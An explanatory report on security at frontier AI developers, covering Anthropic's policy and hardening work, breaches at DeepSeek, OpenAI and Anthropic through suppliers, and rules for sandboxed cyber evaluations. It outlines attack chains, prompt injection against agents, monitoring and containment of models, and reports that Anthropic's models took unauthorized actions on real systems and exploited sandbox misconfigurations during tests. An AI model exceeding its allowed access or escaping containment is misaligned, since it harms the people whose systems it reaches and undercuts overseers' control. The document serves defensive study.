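Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. It is part of a series that began with a complete rewrite of the policy in February. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

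Anthropic now promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections regardless of what other companies do. It may change the specific controls, and it will publish updates in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. It still uses the ASL labels for existing safeguards but no longer lists the controls required for future models, because it found such lists too rigid.

The main text also no longer defines basic and sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. The rewrite removes both the confusing definition and the standard against which Habryka was trying to measure the company.

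Anthropic recommends much stricter protection for models that could automate the work of large research teams. Even malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, shouldn't be able to use these models to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

### The hardening effort of 2026

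In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defenses, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic's August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), gives three reasons. The company's new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were using autonomous AI agents on a scale that older methods of access control and monitoring couldn't handle. The company was also adding infrastructure too quickly for a security team of fixed capacity to keep up.

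One result was that fewer human and automated accounts had standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. The 2025 rule had already made employees' access to the weights temporary, and Anthropic doesn't explain why some accounts still had standing access to the systems that hold them. Permission to run a server may not count as permission to open the weights on it, and the rule for employees may not have covered automated accounts.

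Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless someone has specifically allowed it, so malware can't connect to a thief's server. The cap is still useful because it slows any data sent through allowed connections.

Internal services must now verify each other's identity before they communicate. Without this rule, a service may accept any request that comes from inside the network. An intruder who breaks into a minor system, such as a tool for booking meeting rooms, can then use it to request files from a much more important one. If the important system verifies the sender's identity, it can reject the request.

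Anthropic also retired old infrastructure configurations and shared internal services. Old systems are useful to intruders because few people remember to maintain them, and a break-in at a shared service may reach several teams. The company tightened the isolated environments where it runs workloads and increased its monitoring of individual machines.

Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Exit criteria are better than a fixed end date for such a project, because with a fixed date teams could return before finishing the work.

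Outsiders can't verify the results Anthropic reported. The company hasn't published the exit criteria or the number of accounts with standing access before and after, so the reduction could be small or large. The reassignments are somewhat better evidence that Anthropic took the problem seriously, since it gave up product work to make them.

Anthropic admits that the effort missed the environments used for testing models, especially those run by outside evaluators. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026) that the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems that month through third-party software, though Anthropic said the model weights weren't exposed.

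Security work has since also delayed a new model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company was using the time to develop new protections. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security wasn't satisfactory by January.

### AI agents with employees' permissions

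An AI agent that fixes code or starts training jobs needs credentials. It may have its own account or use the permissions of the person who started it. Most access controls are designed for human users, so they work less well for agents.

An AI agent can't touch a hardware key, so it may have to log in with a stored secret that a thief can copy. If the agent uses an engineer's permissions, it can reach everything she can, including systems unrelated to its task. The logs may then record the agent's actions under her name, even if she knew nothing about them.

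Two-party authorization is hard to staff when many agents request access. If a company has 1,000 agents and each makes five requests a day for sensitive access, people spending one minute on each request would need about 83 hours a day to review them all. That is full-time work for more than ten people, and a minute isn't long enough for a careful check.

Agents are also harder to monitor than employees. A security team would normally investigate an employee who opened 10,000 files at three in the morning, but for an agent this may be routine. An attacker doesn't have to steal an agent's login if he can get the agent to read a document containing a prompt injection. Anthropic worries that attackers could use its own or other companies' models to get into its systems, and that its own models could hack their way out.

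Anthropic's controls restrict what agents can do after they have logged in. The company runs the most autonomous kinds of internal agents in sandboxes or under classifiers, which are models that check an agent's actions. Automated review also checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, classes these measures as "blocking interventions", separately from monitoring done afterwards.

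If a monitor finds an hour later that an agent has damaged a database, Anthropic can restore a backup, but it can't retrieve model weights that someone has already copied. Anthropic had been monitoring its internal coding agents after the fact since at least April, and in August it extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its leading models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

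Some evidence suggests that the sandboxes work. Anthropic checked records of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

The way people handle alerts is less reassuring. A separate automated system at Anthropic flags faulty training tasks, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed its correct warnings as false alarms. The same could happen with warnings about agents, particularly if reviewers receive many of them.

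For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work and have AI analyze them for security threats and other problems. It explicitly includes AI systems among the insiders it wants to monitor. Using AI to analyze the logs could solve the shortage of human reviewers, but the company would also have to secure the AI reviewer.

### A hidden recorder

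On October 9, 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November.

If someone hides a recorder in a meeting room, most digital controls have nothing to detect, because the recorder doesn't log in, open a file or need anyone to approve a request. An hour of compressed speech is about 15 megabytes, which could pass through a bandwidth cap of one megabyte a second in about 15 seconds. The person probably wouldn't need to send the recording over the network, because they could collect the device by hand. The recorder wouldn't expose the model weights, but it could capture executives discussing training methods, unreleased models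 or the company's security.

Anthropic's 2025 report lists surveillance implants in offices and the coercion of employees among the physical attacks it considered. The company's physical controls include several layers of office security, monitoring and rules for guests, though guest rules don't help against employees. Anthropic's October 2024 plans also included regular searches for surveillance equipment and tests in which people try to defeat the physical security.

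A search can miss a device that someone installs the next day, so it also helps to limit how many people know a secret. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. Previously, it had to share them with all regular-clearance staff. The company said that, as it grew, some of the information was sensitive enough to restrict to smaller groups.

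## Two weaknesses reported by outside researchers: DeepSeek in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026

Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's controls comes from Anthropic. Outside researchers provide a different kind of evidence because they find out what a stranger can reach. Two such cases, at DeepSeek in January 2025 and at OpenAI in July 2026, began with ordinary software weaknesses. The researchers didn't need a jailbreak or take any model weights in either case.

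### DeepSeek's open database

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that became famous in January 2025 for R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a much lower cost. R1 was open source, according to SecurityWeek's *Unprotected DeepSeek Database Exposed Chats, Other Sensitive Information*, so there was little reason to steal its weights, but DeepSeek still had to protect its customers' conversations.

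While DeepSeek was in the news, the cloud-security firm Wiz checked its defences from outside. Wiz found about 30 DeepSeek addresses that anyone could reach over the internet. Most were harmless, such as the chatbot, a status page and the documentation for programmers. Wiz then tried ports (numbered entrances to a machine) that websites don't normally use, and within minutes of starting its search it had found two that led to a database with no password.

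The database ran on ClickHouse, an open-source program that many companies use to store and search logs. Any visitor could query it from a page in a web browser. Wiz listed the tables and found one with more than a million log entries, the earliest from January 6. The entries included users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services.

According to Wiz, visitors had full control of the database, so an intruder could presumably have changed or deleted records as well as read the logs. Depending on DeepSeek's settings, an intruder might also have copied passwords and other files from the server. Wiz didn't test this, and says it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there. It evidently saw some of the entries, since it described them. Looking at them seems justified, because table names alone wouldn't have shown that the database held real conversations.

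The database didn't require a login, although even RAND's lowest security level calls for multifactor authentication. Nobody outside DeepSeek needed to reach it, so a firewall should also have blocked connections from the internet. Either control would have stopped Wiz. DeepSeek could also have limited the damage by keeping keys and chats out of its logs, since engineers rarely need the text of a conversation to diagnose a slow server.

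Wiz writes that it disclosed the problem "immediately" and that DeepSeek "promptly secured the exposure". Wiz doesn't say whom it contacted, how it reached them or how long the repair took. It published its findings on Wednesday, January 29, according to the dates in Fortune (2025).

Closing the database kept out new visitors but couldn't recover anything earlier visitors had copied. Wiz found the database in minutes, so other people could have found it too. To be safe, DeepSeek would have had to replace every exposed key and check its records for other visitors. Wiz doesn't report whether the company did either.

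Wiz concluded that with AI, "the real dangers often come from basic risks" and that futuristic threats get too much attention. Wiz sells protection against such risks, so it has a commercial reason to hold this view, but DeepSeek's database is a good example of its point.

### From a help forum to OpenAI's code

Eighteen months later, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm, hacked OpenAI. They were in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Bradbury's *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (2026) names them as Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, and says they began looking for flaws at leading AI developers a few months before publishing their account in September.

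The researchers began with third-party software behind OpenAI's public help forum. The forum runs on Discourse, which uses a library called libheif to process uploaded images. Using Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers found a flaw in libheif that could let an attacker take over the forum's server by uploading a specially made image. The model couldn't turn the flaw into a reliable attack on a standard copy of Discourse. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers used it to produce a working attack overnight.

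After taking over the help forum, Hacktron used a second weakness, in OpenAI's single sign-on, to get into the accounts of people who had logged in there. This gave it access to their ChatGPT accounts and their accounts on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Some of those people worked at OpenAI, and one employee had connected a Codex account to the company's space on GitHub, a service where developers store and share code. Through that account, Hacktron reached an internal code repository. The attack took less than 72 hours from the first look at the image flaw.

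Published reports differ on how many employees Hacktron's attack affected. Hacktron's post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), dates the attack to July 25 and refers to "multiple OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts". Bradbury mentions only one employee's account. Both can be right if Hacktron took over several accounts but needed only one to reach the code.

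The researchers avoided viewing sensitive information. To prove they had got in, they used the employee's Codex account to create a harmless pull request (a proposed code change), and then stopped.

Hacktron proved that it could reach the repository, but not that it could have added malicious code to ChatGPT, because a pull request doesn't change the code until someone accepts it. Reading the code might have been enough for a real attacker, since it could contain passwords or show where to break in next.

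### Why a forum login could open so much

In the OpenAI case, an attacker could take over one of the less important services that share a single sign-on and use it to reach the user's main account. The usual worry about single sign-on is the reverse, that a stolen login will give access to the connected services.

When a user logs in to a forum through single sign-on, the company's central login system checks her password and sends the forum a confirmation of who she is. The forum never receives the password. The confirmation should be valid only at the forum, and only for identifying her. If it grants more than that, or if other services accept it too, whoever controls the forum can use it to act as her elsewhere. An attacker could then reach her main account by breaking into the least secure site connected to it.

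This is easy to overlook because security teams tend to rank systems by what they store. A help forum stores mostly public posts, so it ranks low, and a busy team may leave it until later. But the ranking doesn't account for who logs in. An engineer who answers a customer's question on the forum logs in with the same identity she uses for her Codex account.

Hacktron had to get through several stages, and better controls at any one of them might have stopped it:

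| Stage | What Hacktron gained | What might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Image flaw in the forum software | Control of the forum's server | Processing uploaded images in a sandbox |
| Weakness in single sign-on | ChatGPT and Codex accounts of forum users | Login confirmations that work only at the forum |
| Codex account connected to GitHub | Access to an internal repository | A new identity check before an agent opens internal code |
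| Pull request | A proposed change to the code | Nothing needed to, since a person could still reject it |

The table omits hardware security keys because they may not have helped. A key protects the login step, and these employees had already logged in properly. Pedhapati had looked for this kind of access before. *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*, by Pedhapati and sudi, describes a bug in OpenAI's Atlas web browser that let them capture login tokens for any website. A login token is a string of characters that lets a program act for a user without asking for the password again, so a thief who has one can often skip both the password and the key.

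Hacktron used an AI product both to get into the repository and to create the pull request. Employees connect Codex to their company's code because this makes it more useful, but the connection also means that someone with access to an employee's chat account can reach the repository. Asking employees to confirm their identity each time Codex opened internal code would reduce the risk but interrupt them throughout the day. A sensible compromise might be to ask once a day, or only for the most sensitive repositories.

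### From the report to publication

OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's report. It paid the researchers $6,500 on September 1, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026). Hacktron published its post 50 days after the attack, on Sunday, September 13, judging by the date of CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026).

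Fourteen hours is a fast repair, made easier because OpenAI runs its own login system and could protect every user with one fix. But Bradbury writes that the image flaw also affected dozens of other major online services, which OpenAI could not repair. To protect them, libheif's developers have to correct the library, Discourse and other programs have to adopt the new version, and server operators have to install it.

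Hacktron had good reason to wait after OpenAI's fix because of the other services. Its 50 days would also fit within Project Zero's current deadline, but not the 30-day one planned for 2028. Hacktron had taken under three days to get from the image flaw to OpenAI's code, so other people with the same model could have found the flaw during those 50 days. Project Zero shortened its deadlines because of this problem.

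OpenAI has said little about the break-in, but it later hired Hacktron, which was responsible for it. On November 6, it announced that Hacktron would test the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron had broken in through one of those connections. Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced a separate project with Cathedral, the startup that got into Anthropic's business systems in October. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defences.

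### Comparing the two reports

| | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who found the weakness | Wiz, an established security firm | Hacktron, a small security firm |
| Channel | Direct contact with the company | OpenAI's bug bounty program |
| Time needed to get in | Minutes | Less than 72 hours |
| Time to the fix | "Promptly", with no figure | About 14 hours |
| Reward | None mentioned | $6,500 |
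| Publication | After the fix, on January 29, 2025 | After the fix and the payment, on September 13, 2026 |

The two cases differ most in the channel for reporting a weakness. OpenAI publicly invites reports from hackers who act in good faith, and its bug bounty has written rules, so Hacktron could know in advance where to send its report and roughly what would happen next. Wiz's account of the DeepSeek case mentions no program, contact address or rules. Wiz's report still worked, but a lone researcher who found the same database might have had more trouble getting a response and might have worried about being treated as an intruder.

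The speed of the repairs is harder to compare. An administrator who learns of the problem can put a password on a database, or disconnect it from the internet, in a few minutes. A change to a login system that serves a huge number of users needs testing, because a mistake could lock them all out. Fourteen hours for that change may be a better performance than one hour would have been for DeepSeek's database.

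Wiz could reasonably publish soon after the fix because the weakness existed in only one place, and once DeepSeek closed it, attackers could no longer exploit it. The main argument for waiting longer was that DeepSeek might need time to replace the exposed API keys, but an attacker couldn't get the keys from Wiz's post. Hacktron, however, had to consider other companies that were still running the same forum software.

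The researchers' restraint is difficult to verify in both cases. Each research firm decided for itself how far to go and then described what it had done. DeepSeek and OpenAI could check their logs, but the public has to rely on the researchers' accounts. The pull request was a good choice because it left evidence in OpenAI's own records without requiring anyone to copy secret code as proof.

### Whether $6,500 was enough

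The $6,500 bounty looks small next to the access Hacktron gained. The weakness in single sign-on potentially exposed the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of everyone who had logged in to the forum, and Hacktron used one of those accounts to reach internal code. OpenAI had raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), so Hacktron received 6.5% of the maximum. If the three researchers worked full time for three days, they each earned about $720 a day, before paying for their use of Claude. A criminal could probably have sold the same access for more than $6,500.

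OpenAI responded that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", according to The Hacker News. There is a good argument for this distinction. The image flaw was in a library that OpenAI didn't write. A company can also authorize attacks only on systems it controls, and paying for break-ins at its suppliers would give researchers a reason to attack businesses that never agreed to it.

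The image flaw can fairly be left out when rating the single sign-on weakness, but the attacker's need to control the forum first is a less convincing reason to rate it lower. A login system should limit the damage when an attacker takes over a connected site, so OpenAI should rate the system's weaknesses on the assumption that this will happen at some point. Even without the image flaw, the single sign-on weakness was a way into a very large number of accounts.

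Hacktron's award seems to have been normal for OpenAI at the time. *URGENT*, a paper about a report by the independent researcher Adam Uzonyi, describes how ChatGPT gave him detailed information that hadn't come from his own account. The program rated his report P1, its critical category, and paid him $2,000, less than a third of what Hacktron received.

OpenAI increased its rewards in early November 2026. *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) reports that the company quadrupled them and now pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT and Codex. If the quadrupling applied to this category, the old limit was about $7,500, close to Hacktron's award. OpenAI pays up to $100,000 for exceptional findings, or about $172,000 with bonuses. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) also gives the $172,000 figure.

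The disagreement is probably about whether this was an ordinary critical flaw or an exceptional one. A route from a public forum to internal code seems exceptional enough to deserve more than $6,500, even without the image flaw. OpenAI's decision to raise its rates suggests that it found the old ones too low in general, though it isn't an admission about this case. The company also paid the difference to people who had reported flaws in the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's report came more than two months too early to qualify.

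Security firms have reasons besides the bounty to report a flaw. Hacktron got international press coverage and, by November, a partnership with OpenAI. Wiz demonstrated its skills to a wide audience. A student or hobbyist who finds a similar weakness may have no business to promote, so the bounty is most of the reward. Low bounties are therefore more likely to discourage students and hobbyists than security firms.

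### What AI changed

Claude mainly made the attackers faster. The clearest evidence is from the night Opus 5 produced an attack that Opus 4.8 hadn't managed, with the same researchers working on the same known flaw in the image library. Security teams often postpone repairing a flaw when nobody has a reliable way to exploit it. That is risky if a new model can find one overnight, so these teams should at least review their postponed repairs after each major model release.

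It's less clear how much of the rest Claude did. The Hacker News reports that the researchers used Opus 5 to chain the two flaws together, while Bradbury gives details only about the image flaw. The three researchers also chose the target and had found serious bugs in AI products before. The case is good evidence that a small expert team can now move very quickly, but weaker evidence that an amateur with the same model could have done the same work.

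The speed of an attack also depends on how bad the weakness is. Wiz needed only minutes to find DeepSeek's database, and its post doesn't mention any help from AI. The database had no password, so an attacker could have opened it without a better model.

Both flaws were of kinds that also occur outside AI. Programs mishandled uploaded images, and login systems trusted the wrong site, long before chatbots existed. Any company with a help forum and a shared login could have OpenAI's problem, and any company that keeps logs could have DeepSeek's. The repairs were also conventional, and OpenAI could test its fix by repeating Hacktron's steps.

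## Access through suppliers, contractors and outside testers

Hacktron's route into OpenAI began with an image library that OpenAI hadn't written. AI companies also depend on other firms in less visible ways. They share customer data with analytics services, let sales and HR software read internal records, give contractors accounts, and let outside evaluators test unreleased models for dangerous abilities. Someone who breaks into one of these firms, or works there, may reach the AI company's data or models without getting past the AI company's own defences.

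### Mixpanel's copy of OpenAI's user data

Mixpanel is an analytics firm that records how people use its clients' websites. OpenAI used it on platform.openai.com, where programmers manage their access to the API. On November 9, 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had got into part of its systems and exported a dataset with details of OpenAI's users, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). TechNadu's *Mixpanel Breach Exposes Limited OpenAI API User Analytics Data* reports that Mixpanel blamed phishing by text message.

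The dataset may have contained users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and user or organization IDs. It contained no chats, API requests, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI confirmed that the attacker hadn't obtained any login tokens.

The main danger was more phishing. An attacker who knows a programmer's name, email address and organization ID can email her about that organization's unpaid bill and link to a fake login page. The message looks genuine because few outsiders should know the ID. OpenAI warned users about such messages and recommended multifactor authentication. It didn't advise them to change passwords or replace API keys, which seems right because neither had leaked.

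OpenAI's internal controls could have done little to prevent this theft. Analytics code usually runs in the visitor's browser and sends data straight to the supplier, so a cap on traffic leaving OpenAI's network wouldn't apply. Sending Mixpanel less data would have been more useful. An analytics service can follow a user from page to page with a random identifier, while the client keeps the list that matches identifiers to names. OpenAI gave no reason in its notice for including names and email addresses in the data.

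Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on November 25, 16 days after discovering the intrusion, and OpenAI published its notice the next day. Mixpanel had already told OpenAI that it was investigating, but OpenAI needed the data to work out whose details had leaked. The attacker could have been sending phishing messages in the meantime. A client can shorten this kind of delay by including a deadline for sharing affected data in the contract.

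OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services, notified the affected users and stopped using the firm altogether. It also began wider security reviews of its suppliers and said it was raising its requirements for them, but did not specify the new requirements. The reviews will do more good than dropping one supplier if they lead OpenAI to share less data, because any replacement for Mixpanel could fall for the same trick.

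The first version of the notice mentioned only API users, so TechNadu reported that ChatGPT users were unaffected. On December 19, OpenAI added that the data covered a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help tickets or logged in to the API site. OpenAI had notified them at the same time as the other affected users, so only the public notice was incomplete.

### How Cathedral got into Anthropic

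Mixpanel held a copy of OpenAI's data, but other business software has permission to read the original. When a company connects a meeting-notes app to its calendar and chat, for example, it gives the app a token that grants access to certain records. The app can then read those records at any time without anyone logging in, and so can an attacker who takes over the app or steals the token.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a large-scale data theft through a supplier in August 2025. Thieves stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot made by the firm Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, so the thieves could use the tokens to copy large volumes of those records. They were looking mainly for more credentials, such as passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud.

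Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, also got into Anthropic through third-party business software. It ran its AI agents under Anthropic's bug bounty. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of the findings and published the story on October 26, 2026. *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports the draft's main claim, that the agents needed less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

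According to Anthropic, Cathedral had previously spent several days trying to break directly into Anthropic's software and failed. The two figures are compatible if Cathedral started counting when it turned to the suppliers' products. The failed attempts are slight evidence that Anthropic's hardening effort earlier in the year worked, but they also explain why an attacker would try the suppliers next.

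The exploited software handles administrative and sales tasks at Anthropic and several other companies, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a detailed Chinese summary of the Post's article. Cathedral told the suppliers about the weaknesses but hasn't publicly named the suppliers, for security reasons. Some of the Slack messages Cathedral accessed were about advanced AI models.

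Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of its sales, HR and IT systems. These held business contacts at some customers and partners, along with basic user account records. According to Anthropic, Cathedral didn't reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and "we shut off their access the same day" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). It's unclear whether "the same day" means the day of the first alert or the day of Cathedral's report, and how much of the activity the monitoring missed. Cutting off an intruder on the day of the first alert would be a respectable result, but still too slow to protect a salary list, which an intruder can copy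 in seconds.

Anthropic then closed the exposed routes, informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the weaknesses. Disabling the software was sensible because closing one route doesn't repair the supplier's product. A company can only disable a product if its staff can manage without it for a while.

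### The dispute over the bounty rules

Bug bounties usually require researchers to open only as much data as they need to prove a weakness, as CISA recommends. Researchers should also keep no copies and report everything they did, so that the company can check this against its logs. Many programs forbid using one weakness to move deeper into the network without permission.

A company normally treats its suppliers' systems as out of scope because it can't authorize attacks on them. The boundary is less clear when a supplier's product holds or can read the company's data. A researcher may consider that data part of the company's systems, while the supplier sees an attack on its product. The safest course is to describe the suspected route to both firms and ask before using it, but they may not take a weakness seriously if the researcher can't demonstrate it.

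Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty's rules, not disclosing all its activity in Anthropic's systems, and overstating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice in security research.

Cathedral's reply doesn't answer the accusation about disclosure. A researcher can open very few files and still leave some of his steps out of the report. Anthropic would then have to treat each unexplained login as a possible second intruder. AI agents make this worse because a firm that lets them work for hours may not know everything they opened unless it kept complete logs. Comparing Cathedral's records with Anthropic's would probably settle the question, but neither company's records are public.

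The Post also asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that software that connects to a company's systems is a hard problem for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

His opinion deserves more weight than either company's. Cathedral sells protection against attacks like this one, and Anthropic has an interest in making the intrusion sound small. Yildirim also notes that one of Cathedral's founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's falling-out with Anthropic. OpenAI evidently didn't consider the accusations disqualifying, since it announced its own project with Cathedral a week after the Post's article.

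Anthropic is right that access to salary records is far from access to model weights. The Slack messages are a more serious concern because staff discuss a developer's methods and data in chat. Someone who learns enough about these could build a similar model, a form of theft that Hurel and colleagues call "capability reconstruction". Whether Cathedral could have learned anything that valuable depends on which conversations it could access.

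An Anthropic employee who publicly resigned in September had criticized the company for relying on conventional business software, 凤凰网 reports. Replacing all of it would be expensive, and HR software built in-house would have its own weaknesses. Keeping research discussions in a workspace that sales and HR tools have no permission to read would be cheaper. Tokens should also expire when a tool is no longer in use, just as an engineer's access should end when it is no longer needed.

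### A contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview

An attacker can use an account that someone at a supplier already has, without finding a weakness in the supplier's software. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security weaknesses, so they could fix their software before others had similar tools. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, citing an anonymous source and documentation its reporters had viewed.

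The source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use them. Longer excerpts from Bloomberg's report, in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, describe how the group reached Mythos. Its members look for unreleased models, partly by using bots to search sites such as GitHub for details that developers have left unprotected. They guessed the model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. That format had been revealed in a data breach at Mercor, a startup that works with several leading AI developers, so the breach made the contractor's access more useful.

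Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier's environment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no effect on its core systems. Anthropic confirmed the investigation but not the details, most of which come from one person involved.

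If those details are right, the access check was too permissive. A model's address is hard to keep secret because it follows a pattern and many people need to know it. The server should check whether each account has permission to use the model it requests, so that someone with an account for evaluating one model can't reach another by guessing its address. The source also said that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models, which suggests a general permission rather than a mistake in the settings for Mythos alone.

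The group gave Mythos harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, to avoid detection. It ran no prompts about cybersecurity, according to the source. A monitor for dangerous requests would have found little, but one that compared each account's activity with its assigned work could have flagged the first request.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. His reasoning supports keeping the list of users short, but the group reportedly got in through an evaluation contractor, not one of the 40 companies. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in. This is speculation, since the group started with an insider's account. An intelligence service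 would have to recruit an insider or steal one's login, though it is better at both than the members of a hobbyist forum.

"Leaked" also slightly overstates what happened. The group could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, couldn't copy its weights, so Anthropic could end the access by closing the accounts involved. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story on April 21.

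Contractors can expose material without anyone misusing an account. Hurel and colleagues mention a contractor that left a folder open to the public containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models (training them further for particular tasks). Business Insider, which reported the exposure, found no evidence of malicious use. The contents were less sensitive than an unreleased model, but a rival could have learned something about how Anthropic trains its models.

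### Anthropic's conditions for testing unreleased models

Outside testers often need more than an ordinary customer's access. To find out how much a model could help a hacker, for example, they have to switch off some of the safeguards that would make it refuse. This creates a danger besides theft, because a capable model without those safeguards may do damage outside the test. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's models took unauthorized actions on real computer systems during such tests.

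Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and wrote a set of conditions before resuming the tests. It asked every organization that tests these models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the conditions. They apply in full wherever a partner runs cybersecurity tests with its own tools or test environments, and Anthropic also follows them internally. Customers who use released models with the usual safeguards are exempt.

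The basic condition is that tests run, by default, in a hardened sandbox with no internet access except to the model's own API. The tester has to verify this setup before every evaluation, rather than only at the start of a contract, because someone may open a connection to install a program and forget to close it.

API keys have to stay outside the sandbox, which a tester can arrange by running a small relay program on another machine. The sandbox sends each request to the relay, which adds the key and forwards the request to the API. Neither a model that searches every file in the sandbox nor an intruder who gets in will then find a key to use or leak.

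Testers should also have the model attack the sandbox before the real evaluation. The model first checks the configuration for mistakes and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test runs under close human supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may run thousands of times. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of escaping on any run, ten trials will probably show no escape, even though at least one is very likely over 5,000 runs.

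Two of the conditions concern the task. Testers should confirm that it has a solution, since a model given an impossible task may look for another way to finish it, such as attacking a system outside the test. They should also state in every prompt which targets and actions are in scope, and phrase the limits as instructions. If someone has accidentally left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" is false and may lead the model to conclude that a real website is part of the exercise.

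The last condition is live monitoring of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. The monitor can be another model or a set of rules, but it must be given the scope of the exercise. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Anthropic admits that it previously reviewed most tests only afterwards, from a sample of the records, and relied largely on the test environment's configuration to contain models.

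The conditions provide several layers of protection where there had been mainly one. Their main purpose is to contain the model, though some can also help against human intruders. They wouldn't have stopped the contractor who reportedly shared his access to Mythos Preview, because a sandbox doesn't prevent a legitimate user from sharing his login. The testing organization also does most of the checking itself, so Anthropic still relies on its partners to be careful. Anthropic was preparing separate rules for partners that use Claude Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards.

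### RUSI's map of the risks

Anthropic's conditions apply only to its own models and mainly to one kind of test. Hurel and colleagues, writing for RUSI, proposed a framework for closed models in general. They drew on three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with 39 experts in all, including AI lab staff, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project.

The framework covers seven kinds of security risk:

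| Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on a large number of the model's answers |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the methods to build a similar model |
| Model manipulation | Someone changes the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden behaviour |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model |
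| Accidental exposure | A mistake makes sensitive material available |
| Credential compromise | Someone gets hold of an evaluator's login |
| Access persistence | An account stays active after the work ends, and someone uses it |

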